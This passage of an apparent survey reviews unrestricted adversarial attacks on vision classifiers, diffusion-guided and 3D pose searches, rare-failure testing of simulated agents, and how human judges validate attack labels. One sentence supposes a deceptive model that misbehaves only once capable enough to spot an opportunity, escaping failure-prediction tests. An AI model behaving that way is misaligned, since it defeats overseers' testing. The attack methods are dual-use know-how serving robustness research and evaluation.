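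Fine-tuning also reduced a problem with every attack of this kind. The attack selects images on which the generator and the target model disagree, and some of these are the generator's own mistakes. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit 1% of the time and a classifier misreads 2% of digits. About 3% of the images will look like successful attacks, but in a third of those the classifier is right. When Dunn and colleagues used an ordinary generator without fine-tuning, people saw the intended digit in only 66% of the apparently misclassified images.

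More importantly, Dunn and colleagues found that retraining the classifier did not stop their attack. They fine-tuned a generator against an MNIST classifier, added 80,000 of the generator's images to the training data, and trained the classifier until it labelled almost all of them correctly. Then they fine-tuned the original generator again, against the improved classifier. After 30 rounds, the classifier still mislabelled more than 80% of the images from the newly fine-tuned generator. By contrast, adversarial training against Song and colleagues' attack quickly made it ineffective.

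This resembles Christiano's game with a learned adversary, and here the adversary kept winning. But the classifier had to label every digit correctly, so it could not have the wide safety margin that Christiano's hopes depend on. Dunn and colleagues also had no human labels for this experiment, so some of the apparent errors may be due to badly drawn digits.

The method also works on larger images. After 40 training steps, a fine-tuned version of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, produced pictures that an ImageNet classifier mislabelled more than 99% of the time. Making the classifier give a particular wrong label took longer and made the images much worse. Their score on a standard quality measure typically fell from 70 to about 12, roughly the level of the best generators two years earlier.

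### Changing colour, texture or a face

Editing a real picture gives the attacker a more reliable label, provided the object remains recognizable. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) changed only colour. They shifted the hue of all pixels (their position on the colour wheel) by one amount and the saturation (how colourful they are) by another, and left the brightness alone. Such a shift can turn a red pixel, with red, green and blue values of 200, 50 and 50, into a green one with values of 50, 200 and 50. Two of the three values change by 150, almost 19 times the standard L∞ budget, but turning a red truck green doesn't change its correct label.

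The attack has only two numbers to choose, so it needs no gradient and tries up to 1,000 random colour shifts per image. It reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues did barely better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training on random colour shifts raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1%, much as training on rotations helped against rotations. Hosseini and Poovendran expected the retrained network to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes. The attack is now a standard comparison, and *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for checking such images with human participants, includes it.

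Shifting every colour at once can make a picture look odd, with blue skin or purple grass. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, chose more plausible colours with a network that colours black-and-white photographs. The network receives the photograph's brightness and hints about the colours at a few points. The attack adjusts the hints and their positions until the recoloured photograph fools the target model. It mostly changes objects that could have many colours, such as umbrellas, and keeps objects with a predictable colour, such as roads, close to the original.

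A second attack in the same work adds texture from a picture of the wrong class, preferably one that already resembles the photograph. In the main tests, both attacks had full access to the models and made three ImageNet classifiers give a chosen wrong label at least 98% of the time. An earlier version of the colour attack, which used no hints, coloured a road blue, and the classifier labelled the scene a tench, a kind of fish, although the car on the road was still clearly visible. Bhattad and colleagues suggest that classifiers associate certain colours with certain classes, in this case blue with tench, because photographs of tench often contain blue water.

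*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) edited attributes of a face that can change without making it a different person, such as glasses, age or nose shape. It used editing networks with a separate control for each attribute, and the attack followed the gradient to adjust these controls instead of the pixels. The accuracy of a classifier that labelled faces as male or female fell from 99.7% to 52% when the attack controlled only glasses, and to between 1% and 3% when it controlled three attributes at once. Accuracy stayed above 80% in these cases when the controls were set at random ten times and the worst result was kept, so random edits alone don't explain the full drop.

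This attack depends on the editing network not changing the face's apparent gender, which seems a safer assumption for glasses than for nose shape. It was also less effective with a different editing network, where the classifier was still 70.4% accurate when the attack controlled five attributes. Joshi and colleagues found that the classifier correctly labelled some badly distorted faces, and they wondered whether requiring images to look natural might act as a defence.

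In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) extended attribute editing to street scenes and to face recognition, where the system has to identify a particular person. They report high success rates in making the model give a wrong answer they had chosen, both with and without access to the model. Defences designed around pixel changes failed, as did those designed around attributes.

### Steering a diffusion model

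Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in this research because they produce better images. Their developers mix training images with random noise and train a network to predict the noise. An image x₀ at noise level t becomes

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\eta$$

where η is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise. At each step it predicts the noise, uses the prediction to estimate the clean image, and moves to a slightly less noisy version. Most current models do this on a compressed form of the image, also called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

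An attacker can interfere with a diffusion model's denoising steps or start from an existing photograph. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) interferes with the denoising. LiDAR sensors, which many self-driving cars use, measure distances with laser light. A range image stores one distance per pixel, and a segmentation network labels each pixel as a category such as road, car or building. The diffusion model receives a map of these labels and generates a matching range image, so the map also provides the correct labels for the attack.

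The model denoises normally for the first half of its 50 steps, which establishes the layout of the scene. After each later step, the attack decodes the current latent into a range image, runs the segmentation network on it and compares the output with the map. It then moves the latent z a fixed distance in the direction that increases the error:

$$z_{t-1} = z_{t-1}^{\text{normal}} + s\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}$$

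Here g_t is the gradient of the segmentation loss and s sets the strength of the attack. The remaining denoising steps partly smooth out the change, so the result still looks like a plausible scan.

The standard score for segmentation is the overlap between the predicted and correct areas of each class, averaged over classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. With s = 6, the attack reduced this score by 46.8% for the network whose gradient it used and by 40.1% for a second network. The measured statistical difference between the images and real scans hardly changed.

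These percentages are relative to very low starting scores. Before any attack, the two networks scored only 9.19 and 18.91 on the generated scans, either because the scans did not match their maps well or because the networks performed poorly on artificial scans. The results for common classes are more informative. For cars, the first network's score fell from 42.1 to 5.8.

The study also offers little evidence that dropping the pixel budget makes an attack stronger. Bouras and colleagues emphasize that their unrestricted attack transferred better than a norm-bounded attack with a budget of 0.004. But with a budget of 0.016, the norm-bounded attack lowered the two scores by 91.6% and 60.0%, and its images were slightly closer to real scans on the same statistical measure. The unrestricted attack was not more effective, but it found different failures, which matters for testing.

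Attacks that begin with a photograph first invert it by running the diffusion process backwards to find a noisy latent from which normal denoising would recreate the photograph. They then alter that latent so that denoising produces a similar picture with a different label. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 of the model's 50 steps for this. It adds a change to the latent, denoises it, runs a classifier the attacker has access to on the picture, and follows the gradient back through all the denoising steps to improve the change. It repeats this 20 times and then tests the picture on other classifiers.

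Following the gradient normally requires storing every intermediate step. IDATA uses reversible denoising, so it can recompute each step when needed. This reduces peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes and lets the attack start from a noisier latent. IDATA also changes only the coarse features of the latent, because different classifiers are more likely to respond to those in the same way.

Images made to fool one classifier also fooled ten others 37.6% to 65.0% of the time on average, depending on the original classifier. (The paper gives 43.0% as its lowest average, but that figure includes the original classifier.) The classifiers already mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered photographs. With ResNet-50 as the original classifier, IDATA succeeded 62.7% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the better of two norm-bounded attacks and 60.9% for earlier diffusion attacks. Most of the improvement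 over norm-bounded attacks therefore came from using diffusion, rather than from IDATA's particular method.

An attacker can query the target model instead of relying on transfer. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, invert a photograph over the last five of 20 steps. Before and after each of these steps, they submit slightly different versions of the image to the target and use the probabilities it returns to estimate which change would help the attack. With up to 720 queries per image, they reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%. For four adversarially trained classifiers, all older designs, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 9.6%.

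This attack needs no gradient, so hiding the model's parameters does not prevent it. But it needs exact probabilities, and 720 queries for one image is more than twice the total used by the winners of the phishing contest. A service that reports only a label or limits repeated queries would be much harder to attack this way.

### Budgets under another name

Many of these attacks drop the pixel norm but still try to make the change hard to notice. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes unrestricted attacks as changing an image significantly yet still being able to produce "human-imperceptible adversarial examples". *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) also aims for changes people can't see, and describes an earlier colour attack that keeps the usual optimization but replaces the pixel norm with a measure of how different two colours look to people.

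| Attack | Starting point | What the search changes | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Random latent vector | The latent vector | A penalty for moving far from the random start |
| Dunn and colleagues | Trained generator | The generator's parameters | Continued training for realism |
| Hosseini and Poovendran | Photograph | One hue shift and one saturation shift | A preference for small saturation shifts |
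| Bhattad and colleagues, texture | Photograph | Texture | A small number of steps and a penalty on texture changes |
| Bouras and colleagues | Noise and a label map | The latent during denoising | The strength s and a late start |
| Pan and colleagues | Photograph | Coarse features of the latent | A penalty for visible difference |
| Chen and colleagues | Photograph | The latent during denoising | At most 0.1 per number in each update |

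Song, Dunn, Bouras and their colleagues limit how natural or varied their attack pictures must be, but don't require them to stay close to any given photograph. IDATA's limits are much closer to an ordinary budget. Its loss includes a penalty based on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference like the one behind Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual budget. Pan and colleagues also rejected starting noise levels that took LPIPS above 0.14, which they called a "strict perceptual budget". Bhattad and colleagues likewise named their code "Big-but-Invisible", although their changes are large as measured by a norm.

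These limits affect the results. When Pan and colleagues let IDATA change the fine features of the latent as well, its success rate rose from 65.0% to 67.3%, and the images differed more visibly from the originals. In Chen and colleagues' attack, with half the usual number of queries, two classifiers kept 78.9% accuracy on average when each update could change the latent by at most 0.02, but only 22.4% at the standard limit of 0.1. How robust a classifier looks could therefore depend heavily on a number that few readers would recognize as a perturbation budget.

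Such limits are practical because they let researchers skip the human labelling that Song and colleagues paid for. Larger changes would bring back the problem of deciding what a generated picture shows, and people do not always agree on that. But the attackers whom Gilmer and colleagues described rarely need to hide a change from someone who has the original. A defence that withstands IDATA has been tested only against a search for changes that are hard to see, and an unrestricted attacker could try much more.

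Even an attack with no such limit can find only the failures its tools can produce. A GAN trained on MNIST generates MNIST-style digits, and a face editor changes only the attributes it has controls for. This can make a classifier look more robust than it is. A classifier that had learned to resist everything Song and colleagues' fixed generator could produce would have passed their test, but in Dunn and colleagues' retraining experiment, a generator that could keep learning went on finding new failures.

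## Searching rendered scenes, object poses and simulated conditions

A 3D renderer draws the requested object more reliably than an image generator, which sometimes draws something else when told to draw a 3. The renderer takes a digital model of an object, such as a school bus, along with the object's position, the lighting and the camera settings, and calculates the picture a camera would take. The label "school bus" stays correct even if the bus is on its roof, so an attacker can search through poses, lighting, backgrounds or weather without paying people to label every picture. Simulators have the same advantage for systems that act, because they record whether a simulated car hit a wall. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) recommended simulated environments for this reason to researchers who wanted to move beyond the perturbation budget.

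### Three ways to search

Six numbers describe the pose of a rigid object, three for its location and three for its rotation. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, write the search for a pose w that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label t as

$$w^* = \arg\max_{w} f_t\big(R(w; \phi)\big)$$

where R is the renderer, φ is everything in the scene that stays fixed, and f_t is the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

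The simplest method is to try random poses. If the classifier fails on a share p of all poses, then n random poses include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of finding a failure takes roughly 3/p poses, which is about 300 when p is 1% and about three million when p is one in a million. A tester who finds no failures in 3,000 random poses can therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand.

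A gradient search backpropagates the loss through the classifier and then through the renderer to the pose. Standard renderers include steps that have no useful gradient, such as deciding which surface gives a pixel its colour. A differentiable renderer replaces these steps with smooth approximations, which somewhat reduces picture quality.

Black-box search needs only the classifier's outputs. One version, finite differences, changes each number slightly in both directions and measures the effect on the loss:

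$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}$$

Alcorn and colleagues represented each angle by its sine and cosine, so they had nine numbers to adjust and needed 18 renders per step. Applied to the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, the same method would need 6,144 classifier runs per step.

They compared the three methods on the 50 wrong labels that random search had found most often for each object. All three started from a promising random pose and took 100 steps. Finite differences reached the target label in a median of 92% of attempts, random search in 78%, and the differentiable renderer in 32%. The differentiable renderer's gradients were noisy, and the loss varies irregularly with the pose, much as it did in Engstrom and colleagues' tests of rotated images. The comparison is rough, since the two renderers produced slightly different pictures and a finite-difference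 step uses many more renders than a random-search step.

### Strange poses of familiar objects

For their main experiment, Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, each from an ImageNet class relevant to traffic, such as school buses, fire engines and traffic lights. From ordinary angles, the classifier Inception-v3 labelled 83.2% of the renders correctly, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs. They then placed each object at random in front of a plain background, facing any direction and at widely varying distances. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right on only 3.09% of poses. Brighter or dimmer lighting made little difference. Tilting an object about 8 degrees from a correctly classified pose was typically enough to cause an error.

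The renderer ensures that a bus is in the scene, but people may not be able to recognize it in the picture. Some random poses put the object far away or so close that it extends beyond the frame, and the correct answers were concentrated among the nearer poses. Alcorn and colleagues consider labelling an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. The 97% error rate therefore includes both pictures that belong in A_u, such as a clearly visible overturned bus, and pictures with no clear correct label.

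Their results on whether the same poses fool other models also need careful interpretation. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence, and another ImageNet classifier mislabelled 99.4%. But AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so choosing poses that had fooled Inception-v3 made almost no difference to its error rate. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs, is more informative. On 13 objects that it recognized well from ordinary angles, YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, but on only about 19% of a smaller sample that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly.

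Training AlexNet on strange poses helped mainly with the objects used in training. Its error rate on random poses of those 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but for seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. AlexNet had apparently learned what the training objects look like from all sides, but little about how other objects of the same kind look.

Larger networks later did much better. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that very large networks trained on very large datasets were "quite robust". *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of them, a version of EfficientNet, still failed on 14.5% of random poses. At that rate, an attacker trying random poses would need about seven attempts on average to find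 one that fools the network.

### Do rendered failures occur with real objects?

A classifier might fail on a render because of an unrealistic surface or shadow rather than the pose. To check, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and recreated the poses with their digital models. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, the classifier also misclassified 98.3% of the renders. When the photograph looked ordinary, it classified about 45% of the renders correctly, perhaps because something other than the pose caused the original error.

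Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled test with *3DB*, a tool that renders many combinations of digital objects, backgrounds and changes chosen by the user, and reports where a model fails. They built a digital copy of a real room and used 3DB to test a ResNet-18 classifier on simulated scenes. For each object, they picked five scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, recreated them in the real room and photographed them. The classifier's success or failure on the photographs matched the simulation 85% of the time. Because half the chosen scenes were failures, a simulation with no predictive value would have matched about 50% of the time. Results for metal objects such as the hammer and drill matched less reliably.

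3DB mostly measures average performance instead of searching for the worst case, which makes it useful for finding out why a model fails. For example, ResNet-18 was less accurate on a coffee mug when the inside was visible. Leclerc and colleagues suspected that it relied on seeing coffee, so they rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. ResNet-18 gave every mixture the same label from only 20.7% of viewpoints. Combining changes also revealed failures that testing them separately would miss. For example, the classifier usually recognized an orange rendered at double size, but not against one brightly lit mountain background.

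A search for the worst case needs a more accurate renderer, because it can exploit any flaw in the images. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this by searching for whole regions of viewpoints that cause errors. They train a neural radiance field (NeRF) on about 100 images of an object. This network learns the colour and density at each point in space and can then render the object from new viewpoints. The search varies the camera's position and direction within limits meant to keep the object recognizable to people.

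The gradient through this renderer exists but would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for one 400-by-400 image. ViewFool instead draws 50 random viewpoints from a bell-shaped distribution, measures the loss at each, and moves the distribution towards those with the highest loss. The gradient for its centre μ is

$$\nabla_\mu \mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}\left[L(u)\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

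where u is a sampled viewpoint, before the method squeezes it into the permitted range, and σ is the spread. If viewpoints to the left of the centre have a loss of 3 and those to the right a loss of 1, the distribution moves left. A hundred such steps take 5,000 renders.

ViewFool also rewards the search for keeping the distribution of viewpoints wide, because a real camera will never be in exactly the planned position and a flaw in the NeRF is unlikely to fool the classifier across many viewpoints. In tests on 100 digital objects, the best viewpoints found without this reward fooled one classifier on 91% of NeRF renders but only 77% of images of the original 3D models. With the reward, the figures were 92% and 88%. ResNet-50 mislabelled 54% of images from random viewpoints in the permitted range, but the best viewpoint found by searching fooled it for 98% of objects.

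Dong and colleagues then filmed eight real objects, each from around the viewpoint that the search had found for it. ResNet-50 mislabelled at least 81% of the frames for seven of them, including a shoe, a keyboard and a pineapple. It never mislabelled the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

The ImageNet-V test contains 10,000 renders of objects from bad viewpoints. Most of the 40 classifiers tested were 70% to 80% accurate from natural viewpoints, but none exceeded 50% on ImageNet-V. Adversarially trained networks also did poorly, which is further evidence that robustness to small perturbations carries over only weakly to other kinds of change.

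Defenders can also train on the viewpoints that cause misclassification. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that ViewFool does not find diverse enough viewpoints for this. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore searched for several clusters of viewpoints per object and trained on those. They report significant improvements for various classifiers and present a method that certifies predictions within a radius of viewpoint changes rather than pixel changes.

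### Objects built to fool a classifier

An attacker who makes the object can reverse the problem, by leaving the viewpoint to chance and searching for a surface pattern that works from almost anywhere. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did this by optimizing an average over many views:

$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

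Here x is the object's original texture, x′ is the altered one, and t renders the object at a random angle, distance and brightness. The first term rewards confidence in the wrong label y_t. The second penalizes visible differences in colour, so this attack still has a soft limit on the size of the change.

The gradient is easier to calculate for textures than for poses. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the attack needs no special differentiable renderer. In simulation, the classifier gave 200 altered objects the attacker's chosen wrong label in 83.4% of random views on average.

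Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed two objects after a search that allowed for camera noise and inaccurate printer colours. They photographed each object 100 times from different angles. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16, and correctly in two. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs and correctly in ten. It always labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly. An attack can therefore survive changes in viewpoint, but these attackers had full access to the classifier, unlike those in Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars.

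### Finding an agent's rare failures

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are rare and each test is expensive. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule above, it would need about 300 million accident-free miles to be 95% confident that its cars have at most one accident per 100 million miles.

The experiments tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body with 21 joints and failed if the body fell. The tester could choose the starting conditions (the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial posture) but not the random events that followed.

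Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict how likely an agent is to fail from each starting condition. After about 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, which left few failures to learn from. They therefore trained the predictor on records from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often. To test the finished agent, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

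| Agent | Episodes to find a failure, random | Episodes, guided | Median saving in episodes | Time, random | Time, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

These are medians over five agents of each kind. Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid, which reduces the speedup to a factor of 27 for driving and 61 for the humanoid.

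The same predictor can also help estimate how often failures happen. The tester runs risky starting conditions more often than they normally occur and gives each failure correspondingly less weight. If a posture comes up 50 times as often in the test as in normal use, a fall from it counts as one-fiftieth of a fall. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 episodes with this method and 510,000 with random testing.

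A simpler method reran the agent from every starting condition that had caused a failure during training, and it often did much better than random testing. But one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed on others, so the test found nothing, which shows that a fixed set of known failures can make an unsafe agent look safe.

A related weakness is that the predictor assumes the finished agent fails in ways similar to its weaker versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient when this assumption is false. If a deceptive model misbehaves only once it is capable enough to recognize an opportunity, its weaker versions might provide no similar failures for the predictor to learn from. Uesato and colleagues also drew starting conditions only from the distribution used to define the task, which is a much narrower search than Christiano's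 adversary would make.

Simulators can record a failure without showing that the agent could have avoided it. Some mazes are very hard, and some postures may make a fall inevitable. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes failures that maze difficulty does not explain. Navigation agents that matched human performance on average failed completely on some mazes that random sampling almost never produced. They kept failing after the researchers removed many of the walls, which made the mazes surprisingly simple.

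### Newer models, and poses that people find hard

Ollikka and colleagues tested how well people, vision networks and vision-language models (which answer questions about pictures) recognize objects in unusual poses. Each trial offered two names for the object, so guessing would be right half the time. People with unlimited time chose correctly in 98.9% of trials, and five vision networks averaged 67.1%. Among the vision-language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, GPT-4o 84.8% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%.

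These models are from 2024, so we can infer little about current ones from their scores, but Gemini's result shows that a general-purpose model can recognize objects in unusual poses. The result is weaker evidence about how such a model would handle attacks, because the researchers chose from random rotations and did not search for poses that fooled Gemini. About half the rotated pictures had fooled EfficientNet, which made the test somewhat harder for similar networks.

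When people saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy on unusual poses fell to 69.8%. Many of the hardest pictures showed a long object end-on or hid its most distinctive part. Even the 98.9% may overstate how well people recognize such objects, because they only had to choose between two names. An attacker who searches only for model errors may find views of objects that nobody could name unaided, so limits on the viewpoint, like ViewFool's, partly serve to keep the correct label meaningful.

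In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for 3D changes that would mislead vision-language models, generating them from single photographs. The resulting pictures fooled various models, and the researchers reproduced them with physical objects. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead studies small perturbations, and finds that they significantly change how models describe an object they receive as a cloud of points in space. It also notes that small changes to a shape are often easier to see than small changes to pixels.

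For robots, the same kind of search can turn occasional failures into frequent ones. *Eva-VLA* (2025) tested four models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Under normal conditions, they failed on 4.0% to 23.5% of tasks. The search varied the objects' positions, the lighting, or a printed patch in the scene. On long tasks, the worst object positions made two models fail almost every time, probably because early errors affected later steps. Bad lighting led to incomplete grasps, and patches made the robots move back and forth or lose contact with objects.

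### When the simulator is a learned model

A NeRF is a neural network rather than a renderer with fixed rules, so it can have adversarial examples of its own. *NeRFool* (2023) attacked NeRFs that build new views from a few source images, using small changes to those images to degrade the rendered picture from a chosen viewpoint. A tester who relies on such a renderer could mistake its errors for the classifier's.

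Self-driving developers increasingly use generative world models, which produce realistic traffic videos from a road map and boxes that mark where the vehicles are. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attacked two of these models by slightly changing the encoded map and boxes. In the early denoising steps, the attack keeps the video close to the normal one so that it still looks realistic. It then steers the remaining steps towards a chosen change, such as an added vehicle. Training on the altered videos reduced an object detector's performance by about 4% and a route planner's by about 20%.

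The attack requires full access to the world model, and someone with that access could probably corrupt the training videos more directly. The attack is better evidence that learned simulators are fragile than that anyone is likely to use it.

It also shows a drawback of replacing a conventional simulator with a learned one. A conventional simulator includes only the vehicles somebody put in the scene, but in a generated video vehicles can appear or vanish regardless of the map and boxes, so someone has to watch the video to find out what it shows. For the more vulnerable of the two models, people judged 55% of the targeted attacks successful, while GPT-5 judged 30% successful.

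## What is the correct answer when any change is allowed?

People and GPT-5 disagreed about how many of the altered traffic videos showed what the attacker wanted, and no label existed to show which count was right. A perturbation budget avoids this problem because the altered image keeps the original's label. When the attacker may submit any input, someone has to decide the correct answer. Testers can take it from a similar input that already has a label, from the instruction they gave an image generator, or from a panel of people.

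All of these sources are sometimes wrong, and an attack tends to find their mistakes as well as the model's, just as it tends to find the mistakes of an image generator.

### When a small change alters the correct answer

Most research on adversarial examples concerns models that are sensitive to irrelevant changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) described the opposite fault, in which a model is insensitive to changes that matter. They could alter what almost any MNIST or ImageNet image showed without changing the network's hidden activations.

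Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this fault within a perturbation budget. Starting from an image x that the classifier f labels correctly, an invariance-based attack looks for an image x* with

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad o(x^*) \ne o(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \epsilon$$

where o again gives the true label. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly robust model still labels it 3. The altered image is in A_u, but a standard robustness test would count it as a success for the model, because the test still uses the old label.

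Robustness can itself cause this fault. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that a classifier which gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, since no change to the image alters its answer. A more realistic digit classifier might first turn every pixel below half brightness black and every other pixel white, much like the filter that Tramèr and Boneh found in an MNIST network. If an attacker adds a stroke at 40% brightness to a black background, people see it clearly, but the filter turns it black. The attacker can therefore change a 1 into a 4 while the filtered image stays exactly the same.

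Tramèr and colleagues automated the attack for MNIST. For each digit, their program took training images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, and found the one closest to the original. It then made the original as similar to that image as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. With an L∞ budget of 0.4, the automated attack succeeded on 37% of images and the manual one on 88%.

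They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that budget. It gave 96% of the automatically altered images their original label, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of those images and only 12% of the hand-altered ones. The certificate remained valid even though the network should have changed its answer for many of these images.

On the images that had changed people's answers at this budget, an undefended network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended networks, several of which had been designed for other kinds of change. Adversarial training made networks more likely to miss such changes, even with budgets below 0.1.

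Such images are unusually easy to find in MNIST, because its digits are nearly black and white and its budgets are very large. Bartoldson and colleagues found that even for photographs and smaller budgets, an image close to the original does not always keep the same correct label. With the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled those images, and 727 no longer showed the original object clearly enough to count as valid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, but the standard test still counts these images as failures of the network.

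Three raters from one team cannot establish the exact share. The estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole test also assumes they would correctly label all 7,371 images the network got right. But the result is a reason to doubt that even changes within the standard budget always preserve the label.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A perfect measure would always place images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels, so one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every image correctly, by finding the closest example. Approximate measures, such as Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual distance, can still be useful, but a tester who relies on one has to accept some wrong labels.

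### What the generator was told to draw

The class that an image generator is told to produce is a more reliable label for some classes than for others. When Song and colleagues attacked the two certified MNIST networks, people agreed with the intended label for most of the generated digits, but for only 48.3% and 57.3% of the intended 1s. A tester who trusted the intended label would have counted every intended 1 as a classifier mistake, although about half did not look like a 1 to most judges.

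The search may have contributed to this, because Song and colleagues switched off the auxiliary classifier's part of the loss in the MNIST experiments. Only the penalty for moving far from the random starting point made the search less likely to turn a 1 into something else.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that the classifier is usually at fault. Small changes to many inputs can add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. A classifier, which turns many pixels into a few scores, should therefore be easier to disturb than a generator, which turns a short list of numbers into many pixels. The argument assumes that the weights are independent, which is not true of trained networks, and Song and colleagues describe their assumptions as strong. The argument plausibly explains why most of the images were valid, but a tester can't use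 it to identify the invalid ones.

### How many judges have to agree?

Asking people is the most direct way to check a label, but the result depends on how the tester combines their answers. Song and colleagues had five workers label images. On ordinary MNIST digits, the workers' majority vote matched the dataset's label 99.6% of the time. All five agreed on only about 40% to 55% of the adversarial images, depending on the dataset.

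Those percentages include images that all five workers agreed did not show the intended class. If Song and colleagues had required all five to choose the intended label, their success rates could not have exceeded about 55%. Under the majority rule, they reported at least 84%. A little disagreement is enough to produce a gap this large. If each of five people independently gives the intended label 85% of the time, the majority does so 97% of the time, but all five do so only 44% of the time.

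A strict rule makes a model look more robust because it excludes attacks that most people would accept, while a lenient one counts errors against the model on images that a sizeable minority cannot recognise. The choice matters most when a single accepted image is enough to refute a defence. The contest planned by Brown and colleagues works this way, so it requires the judges to be unanimous.

Even unanimous judges make mistakes. Suppose three judges each wrongly accept 5% of bad images, and their errors are independent. All three accept a bad image with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125. An attacker who submits 10,000 bad images will therefore get 1.25 accepted on average, and has a 71% chance of getting at least one accepted.

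The number rises sharply if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the bad images are so deceptive that each judge accepts them 90% of the time, and that each judge accepts just over 4% of the rest. Each judge's overall error rate is still 5%, but about 74 of the 10,000 images get past all three. An attacker who learned to produce only deceptive images would succeed with 73% of submissions. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images suggest that this happens in practice, since most of the raters often made the same wrong choice about the same image.

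An ambiguous picture can be counted as a clear model error by chance, even when no judge is deceived. If a picture looks equally like a bird and a bicycle, three judges who have to pick one will all say "bird" one time in eight. An attacker whose target model answers "bicycle" could submit eight such pictures and expect one to count as a clear error. Allowing judges to call a picture ambiguous will catch many of these, though probably not all.

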